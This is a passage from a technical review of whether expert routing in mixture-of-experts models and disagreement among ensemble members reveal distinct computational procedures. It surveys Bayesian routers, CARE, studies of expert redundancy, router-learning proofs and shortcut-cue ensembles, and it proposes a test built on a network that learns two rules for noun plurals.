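*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) applied a similar idea to a language model with 3 billion parameters, which runs 8 of its 40 experts per token. A Bayesian router represents a range of plausible routing scores instead of a single set. Li built six kinds, including an ensemble of ten routers, and tested whether expert selections stayed the same when noise was added, whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar questions. The table shows results for four routers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

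| Router | Overlap of selections after noise (Jaccard) | Calibration error, elementary science | Accuracy, elementary science | Accuracy, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.650 | 0.252 | 74.6% | 55.0% |
| Random selection at a fixed temperature | 0.722 | 0.107 | 71.6% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten routers | 0.824 | 0.071 | 73.8% | 48.4% |
| Learned distribution of scores | 0.897 | 0.015 | 74.0% | 49.4% |

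The Bayesian routers were much better calibrated. Li concludes that this did not reduce accuracy. That is true for elementary science, but in medicine accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

The noise test is also harsher than it sounds. In the detailed analysis of the ordinary router, Li applied noise equal to 1% of the average length of a token's vector to each of its 1,536 coordinates, so the total noise is about 39% as long as the vector. An overlap of 0.650 means roughly six of the eight experts stayed the same, which may not indicate an especially fragile router.

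Li trained the model on elementary science questions and tested how well different uncertainty signals picked out unfamiliar medical questions. Each signal was rated by the probability that it is higher for a random medical question than for a random science question, so guessing gives 0.5. The entropy of the expert selection reached 0.679 with the ordinary router and at most 0.692 with the four Bayesian routers tested. With the router that learns a distribution of scores, the variance of those scores reached 0.844, slightly below the 0.853 for the entropy of the model's final answer. For easy science questions from another dataset, which were closer to the training questions, none of these signals got much above 0.6. Li did not include the ensemble of ten routers in this test.

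None of this shows that the model had rival answers. Router uncertainty can be high even when the choice of experts would not change the output. In the merged OLMoE models described earlier, quite different selections of experts often added almost the same vector to the hidden state. Router uncertainty also rises on shuffled text, so it may only reflect unusual input. Veselý and Jitaru's approach would help, because researchers could run the model with each of the ten routers separately and compare the final answers.

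### Treating the parts of a sum as votes

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) treats additive experts as ensemble members. Its method, CARE, works on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Each adapted layer has 16 of these additions as experts and adds a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the frozen weights' output.

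CARE uses two signals. The first is how concentrated the router's probabilities are. It selects experts in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, so a token with a clear favourite gets few experts. The second is the disagreement among the selected experts, which is the variance of their output vectors $e_i$ around the weighted mean $\bar e$, relative to their average squared length:

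$$D = \frac{\sum_i \tilde p_i \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2}{\sum_i \tilde p_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\tilde p_i$ are the routing weights of the selected experts. If $D$ exceeds 0.55, CARE may add up to two more experts.

Saliencro and colleagues present a proof that $D$ estimates epistemic uncertainty, but the proof begins by treating the experts as members of an ensemble, which is the point at issue. The algebra shows only that $D$ is a variance. Suppose that the selected experts' outputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other, as unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Then

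$$D = 1 - \sum_i \tilde p_i^{\,2}$$

With equal weights, $D$ is 0.5 for two experts and 0.75 for four. Four experts that each add a different piece of information would therefore count as disagreeing strongly. In this case $D$ also depends only on the routing weights, so it would not be a separate signal from them.

In practice, the disagreement term slightly improved the detection of shifted inputs, which Saliencro and colleagues took from harder and more ambiguous versions of the same tasks. The probability that a shifted input had higher uncertainty than an ordinary one was 0.640 when uncertainty was measured by the model's highest output probability, 0.651 by routing entropy and 0.668 by CARE, which combines disagreement with router concentration. The disagreement term alone also scored 0.668, so adding router concentration brought no gain at the setting they chose.

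The pattern was reversed for accuracy. With an average of four experts per token, choosing the number of experts by router concentration raised accuracy from 52.8% to 53.7%, and adding the disagreement term left it at 53.7%. The term therefore seems to detect difficult inputs poorly. Neither test measured whether the experts favoured different answers.

### Do experts selected together contribute different things?

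Disagreement between the experts selected for a token would be small if they all did the same work. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested the common idea that each selected expert covers a different part of the token's hidden state. For every expert, they found the 128 main directions of the hidden states that the router sends to it. In six models, these sets of directions differed between experts about as much as they varied within a single expert's tokens.

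They then went through the experts selected for a token in order of router score and measured how much of the hidden state each one covered that the earlier ones had not. They compared each selected expert with the highest-scoring expert that the router had left out. They made this comparison twice, once with the experts that actually preceded the selected one and once with other sets of the same size in their place. If the router chooses experts that complement each other, the selected expert's advantage should be larger with the actual preceding experts.

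The selected expert's advantage over its rival was smaller after the real predecessors than after the substitutes in all 39 combinations of model, layer and position that Tian and colleagues tested. In DeepSeekMoE, the selected expert covered 2.6 percentage points more of the remaining hidden state than its rival after the real predecessors, but about 8.4 points more after the substitutes. This is partly expected, because the router selects experts that suit the same token, and these tend to cover the same directions. However, in OLMoE and Mixtral the result also held with substitutes chosen to leave a similar amount of the hidden state uncovered.

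Despite the overlap, adding the later experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The overlap is in the inputs that experts receive, and two experts with similar inputs can still produce quite different outputs.

Experts' outputs also overlap to some degree. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) averaged each expert's output over a sample of text and estimated how many independent directions these averages span. The estimate was at most 63% to 65% of the number of experts, or about 41 directions for a layer with 64 experts. But averaging hides how an expert's output changes from token to token, and the estimate also falls if some experts have much longer output vectors than others.

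Overlap, or the lack of it, doesn't establish whether two experts agree or conflict. Both could write along the same direction, with one raising the score of "plural" and the other lowering it, or they could write in unrelated directions and both raise that score. Even opposite effects on the same score could be a correction within a sum rather than a conflict, like the 14 and the 6.

A better test would run the layer with one selected expert at a time, so that each gives a complete answer, and compare the model's final predictions. This seems feasible in some models, since DeepSeekMoE predicts text almost as well with one expert as with six. A single disagreement would still be weak evidence, because the missing experts might have supplied a necessary correction. A split that recurred across many irregular nouns would be stronger evidence. For example, one expert alone might lead to "plural"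 for "these sheep" and "singular" for "the lens broke", while another led to the opposite answers. Two rival rules would explain such a recurring pattern much better than an arbitrary division of one sum among the experts.

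## Do the measures find computational modes that were built in on purpose?

Nobody knows how many computational modes OLMoE or Qwen3 has, so researchers can't check whether a routing statistic computed on either model is correct. To find out how often a measure is wrong, they have to test it on cases where they already know the number of modes. Some of these cases should have several modes and others only one, because a measure that always indicated several modes would get a perfect score if every case had them.

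| Measure | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Different experts run on different inputs but apply the same procedure | The network has two procedures, but both sit in the same experts or outside the MoE layers |
| Ensemble disagreement | The members use the same procedure but slip on different inputs | The members use different procedures that agree on the test inputs, or every member has the same two |

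Researchers usually create such cases by planting groups, tasks or cues in the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network has several modes. Suppose they label nouns by the neighbour rule and the ending rule. Let $n$ be 1 after "these", −1 after "this" and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be 1 if the noun ends in s and −1 if it doesn't. The correct label is plural whenever

$$2n + e > 0$$

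A network could compute this one sum for every noun. It would follow both rules perfectly, but it would arguably have only one procedure.

### Proofs that a router can discover hidden groups

*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof that a router can learn to find hidden groups in its data. Each input belongs to one of several groups and consists of short vectors called patches. One patch identifies the group. Another carries the label, positive or negative, in a direction specific to that group. A third is a decoy that looks like the label patch of a different group and is positive or negative at random. The remaining patches are noise. A network has to use the group to tell the label patch from the decoy.

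A single expert in this system scores each patch separately and adds up the scores. A simplified argument shows why that fails. Take two groups, and consider only inputs where the decoy contradicts the label. Let $a$ be the total score of a positive patch in group 1's direction and a negative patch in group 2's, and let $b$ be the total for the opposite pair. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the scores of the patches that identify the groups. Classifying all four combinations correctly requires

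$$a + c_1 > 0, \quad b + c_2 > 0, \quad a + c_2 < 0, \quad b + c_1 < 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a+b+c_1+c_2 > 0$, and adding the last two gives the opposite inequality, so at least one of the four conditions must fail. The decoy contradicts the label half the time, so the expert is wrong on at least an eighth of inputs, however many neurons it has. The full theorem requires decoys and labels to be equally strong on average.

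A mixture that runs one expert per input can do much better. At first, the router sends inputs to experts almost at random, and each expert improves fastest on the group its starting weights happen to suit. The router then learns to recognise the groups and sends each one to experts that classify it well. Chen and colleagues proved that the error on new inputs becomes nearly zero. Under these conditions, a routing record would reveal the groups.

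They also trained mixtures of eight experts on data with four groups. To score the routing, they computed the entropy of the groups among each expert's inputs and averaged it over experts. This dispatch entropy is zero if each expert receives inputs from only one group, and 1.39 (using natural logarithms) if each receives an even mix of all four.

| Model | Accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
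| One linear network | 68.7% | – |
| One nonlinear network | 79.5% | – |
| Eight linear experts | 93.0% | 1.30 |
| Eight nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.10 |

The linear experts show that dispatch entropy can give false negatives. Their entropy suggests that the router almost ignored the planted groups, but together they were far more accurate than one linear network. In a version of the data where no single linear network can exceed 87.5% accuracy, they reached 95.9%. The router must have divided the inputs in some useful way that mostly cut across the groups. A statistic that compares routing only with the categories researchers have in mind will miss such a division.

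In one run with nonlinear experts and perfect accuracy, the router sent each of the four groups to a different expert and left the other four experts unused. The number of active experts matched the number of groups, but this training had no load-balancing loss. Such a loss would have pushed the router toward splitting groups among the unused experts, and the count could have been eight.

A proof from June 2025 extends the idea to numerical predictions. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, assume that the correct value for an input $x$ in group $c$ is

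$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0$$

Each group has its own function $f_c$, which depends on one direction of the input, $w_c$. The groups share the function $g$, but some add it and others subtract it. When an ordinary network trains on all the groups together, the training signals for $g$ largely cancel. Kawata and colleagues constructed a case in which the neurons of a two-layer network never align with $w_g$, the direction $g$ depends on, much better than random directions would. A mixture of experts succeeds because each expert can train on one group, so the signals for $g$ don't cancel.

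Their training has four stages. The experts train first and come to differ slightly in which group they handle best. The router then trains in a single large step, using those differences. Next, the experts start again from random weights and train under a new routing rule, which runs every expert with a score of at least zero. Finally, a separate calculation fits the experts' output weights. The first stage has to be long because the router can't learn until the experts differ.

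These assumptions may fail in language models. Both proofs use equally common groups, each marked by a direction unrelated to the ones that determine the answer, whereas categories of text overlap and vary widely in frequency. Both also need somewhat more experts than groups, but language has far more fine categories than a layer has experts. Language models train routers, experts and hidden states together, usually under pressure to balance the load across experts, and their routers settle early in training. Perhaps most importantly, the proofs concern problems that a single expert of the same kind can't solve. If one expert can handle several categories of text, there is much less to gain from separating them.

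### Languages and facts as planted groups

Falke and colleagues needed groups to plant in their routing testbed that differ token by token, because routers work on single tokens. They rejected random clusters of points as too artificial. They tried sentences from invented grammars but dropped them because the training loss did not change smoothly. They settled on natural text in the eight languages described earlier. The router sends each token to 4 of 32 experts, so each language could have four experts to itself.

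The tokens typical of one language were found with a classifier trained to identify the language from a single token. It had no attention step, because with attention it could have identified the language of a digit from the words around it. The classifier was right 79% of the time, and the purity score covers only tokens it classified correctly and confidently.

Across the 98 balancing set-ups, models with purer and more evenly used experts had lower prediction error. The rank correlation between error and a score combining purity and evenness was −0.80. When Falke and colleagues trained models with the same set-ups on an ordinary mix of text, the correlation between the testbed score and the new models' error was only −0.28. They conclude that prediction error on ordinary text is too unreliable at this scale to identify good routing. Alternatively, success at separating languages may be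 weak evidence about which divisions help on ordinary text.

Purity depended heavily on the balancing set-up, so low purity is not evidence that a text has no separable groups. Purity also depended on the layer. In an eight-layer model, the first MoE layer had low purity in every run, while the last MoE layer had higher purity than any of the one-layer models.

High purity shows only that the router has divided the tokens by language, since the experts could still process them in the same way.

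A study from June 2026 planted tasks instead of languages. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, took relations such as the one between a landmark and its country from a public database. For each relation, they combined 200 pairs of names with five sentence patterns. They trained one-layer models on 10 to 40 of these tasks, with up to nine experts, in three ways. One used only the ordinary prediction loss, another added a load-balancing loss, and the third added a loss that told the router which expert to use for each task:

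$$L_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \log p_{x,e_x}$$

Here $p_{x,e_x}$ is the router's probability for $e_x$, the expert assigned to token $x$'s task. The table shows accuracy averaged over all combinations of tasks and experts, and the routing pattern in an example with 20 tasks and seven experts.

| Training | Routing by task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | – | 87.9% |
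| Several experts, prediction loss only | Diffuse | 89.1% |
| Several experts, with load balancing | Diffuse | 88.9% |
| Several experts, with task labels for the router | Clear | 90.1% |

Ordinary training did not give the distinct tasks distinct experts. This may be a false negative, or the tasks may share one computational mode. A single expert did nearly as well as several, so the tasks hardly needed dividing, and all of them require continuing a sentence pattern and looking up a name. If looking up countries and looking up birthplaces are the same procedure applied to different facts, the diffuse routing correctly indicated one mode, and the clear routing that the labels produced would be a false positive.

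Nandakumar and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model with a separate expert for each task can exist. In their construction, the attention step separates the sentence pattern from the name, and the router uses only the pattern. The proof does not show that training finds such a model. Even in this construction, every expert has one block of neurons for continuing patterns and another for looking up names, so the experts differ more in what they store than in how they work.

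### Specialisation without groups in the data

In the next experiment, the researchers could check directly what each expert had learned. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny models to compress a list of numbers and reconstruct it. Each number is a planted feature, and most are zero in any given input. An expert with weight matrix $W$ and offset $b$ outputs

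$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix has fewer rows than there are features, so an expert that stores many features has to let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. If $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself is

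$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

It is 1 for a feature that does not overlap with any other, and 1/2 for each of two equally strong features stored in the same direction.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts and 100 features each, and compared the features each expert stored with the inputs the router sent it. Of the 1,000 experts, 387 stored exactly one feature without much overlap, and 461 stored no feature cleanly. The router chose the 387 experts for 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs that contained their feature, and 67.2% of inputs that contained only that feature. Routing therefore reflected what the experts stored, but only weakly when several features occurred together.

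The features occur independently of each other, so the data contain no groups for a router to find. The experts still specialised, in ways that depended on the router's starting weights. When Chaudhari and colleagues set those weights so that each expert began with certain features, the experts tended to store the most important of them cleanly. In a smaller test with two features and three experts, the router used one, two or all three experts from three different starting points, so counting active experts would have given three different results for the same task. The model that used all three had the lowest error.

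The experts in these models also all do the same work, compressing and reconstructing, so they differ in what they store but not in how they do it. The models are far simpler than a transformer, with no attention and usually one active expert, so the link between routing and storage may be much stronger or weaker in a language model.

### Ensembles with two cues to choose from

For ensembles, researchers can plant two cues that both predict the label perfectly and see which one each member uses. Shah and colleagues did this in 2020 with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Yunis (2026) reports in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and that ensembles did too. Replacing the photograph did not change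 the predictions.

Low disagreement in such an ensemble correctly indicates that the members use the same cue. Taking it to mean that the data allow only one solution would be a false negative. *Exploring new ways* (2023) warns more generally that networks trained from different seeds tend to learn similar features and may all pick up the same misleading one. The BERT copies did vary in their use of a shortcut, so the outcome depends on the task, and perhaps on how much easier one cue is than another.

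Yunis got networks to use the photograph by training them in rounds. After each round, he found the three most important input directions of every weight matrix and barred the next network from using them. He then tested each network on images whose digit didn't match the label, and on others whose photograph didn't match. In early rounds, swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 60%. Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so the later networks were following the photograph, not just damaged by the restrictions.

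The later networks were also less accurate on ordinary images, so some of their disagreement with earlier ones came from extra mistakes. Only the swap test identified the cue. The method did not improve larger image classifiers, and several other ways of making language models diverse did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

Rewarding disagreement directly is a less reliable way to recover planted cues. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on images in which two to four cues all predicted the label. They rewarded the networks for disagreeing on extra images, some real and some from an image generator, that broke the link between the cues. The table shows how many networks stopped relying mainly on the easiest cue, with ranges covering five ways of rewarding disagreement.

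| Images | Easiest cue | No reward | Reward on real images | Reward on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 0% | 1–16% | 4–11% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 0% | 6–38% | 2–23% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 0% | 0–14% | 0–9% |

Measured disagreement was typically over 50% higher than in the ordinary ensembles, but most networks still relied mainly on the same cue, so much of the extra disagreement didn't reflect a change of cue. For the coloured shapes, most of the networks that abandoned colour used size, and at most two in a hundred used shape. Accuracy on images like those in training also fell, from 100% to between 73% and 92%.

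Even the small numbers in the table may be too high. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the cue whose test images it classified most accurately, so a network that had learned little would still be assigned to some cue, perhaps by a narrow margin. Reporting each network's accuracy on every cue would show which networks had clearly switched.

Disagreement can detect different tendencies that designers built into models. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes models designed to favour different kinds of feature. These models made mistakes on different parts of the data even when their overall accuracy was similar.

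### A test for the two-rule network

None of these experiments combines a known number of procedures with both measures and an intervention. An experiment based on the noun example could. Researchers would use invented nouns, such as "blick" and "blicks", so that the network couldn't rely on memorised plurals. The network would have one attention step and one MoE layer that runs a single expert per token, with no path around the experts. The researchers would train four versions, with perhaps 20 seeds each.

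| Version | Labels | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both rules | Learned |
| B | Ending rule only | Learned |
| C | Both rules | Nouns after "this" or "these" to expert 1, others to expert 2 |
| D | Ending rule only | Same as C |

All four versions use the same sentences, so word frequency and position cannot explain a difference between them. The experts in C should learn different rules, while both experts in D learn the ending rule. C and D have identical routing records, so no routing statistic can distinguish them and the intervention is needed to tell them apart.

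For A and B, the researchers would compute the mutual information between the chosen expert and whether "this" or "these" comes before the noun. The 20 networks from B provide the main null distribution. If there were no real difference between the versions, a network from A would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20. The researchers would get a second null by applying random router matrices to A's own hidden states, because A has to keep track of "these" and B doesn't, so A's hidden states may separate the nouns more clearly even if all its experts compute the same sum.

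The intervention would send nouns that follow "this" or "these" to the experts that normally process bare nouns. It would keep the hidden state and routing weight fixed and use matched experts as a control. If the bare-noun experts apply the ending rule, the answers should change as follows.

| Phrase | Normal answer | Answer after rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| these blick | Plural | Singular |
| these blicks | Plural | Plural |
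| this blick | Singular | Singular |
| this blicks | Singular | Plural |

Two answers change in opposite directions, which an expert that only promotes "singular" or "plural" could not cause. The reverse test would send bare nouns to the other experts, and the answer should then stop depending on the final s. Real results would be less clear, because experts would receive nouns unlike those they trained on. Version C shows how clear the result should be when the experts hold different rules, and version D shows what happens when they don't.

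| Routing depends on "this" or "these" more than in the nulls | Rerouting changes the rule | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Different experts apply different rules to different nouns |
| Yes | No | The experts divide the nouns but process them in the same way |
| No | Yes | Some experts hold different rules, but the router doesn't choose between them by the preceding word |
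| No | No | All the experts compute one sum, or each contains both rules |

The ensemble test needs different training data, because versions A and B leave no choice of rule. Researchers would train 20 networks only on phrases such as "these blicks" and "this blick", where the rules agree, and test them on "these blick" and "this blicks", where they conflict. Some disagreement would come from ordinary mistakes. If two networks each slip independently on a share $\epsilon$ of phrases, they disagree on

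$$2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$$

of them, or 9.5% if each slips on 5%. The error rate has to come from conflicting phrases, which are harder. In the sum $2n+e$, the total is 3 or −3 when the cues agree but only 1 or −1 when they conflict. Networks from version A, stopped at a similar accuracy on ordinary phrases, could supply this baseline because they all learned the same answers to the conflicting ones. Kappa would be misleading here. If one network always follows the neighbour rule and another always follows the ending rule, one is always right by either rule and the other always wrong, so kappa is zero, as if their answers were unrelated rather than opposite.

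If the networks fell into two groups, with little disagreement within each and nearly complete disagreement between them, that would suggest that networks trained from different seeds had learned different rules. To confirm this, researchers would change "these" to "this" in one test and remove the final s in another, and see which change reverses each network's answer. Disagreement no higher than the baseline would mean that all the networks resolved the conflict the same way, as in the digit and photograph experiment, and the same two changes would show which cue they relied on. If disagreement were moderate between nearly all pairs, with no clear groups, the networks would more likely be combining both cues in slightly different proportions.
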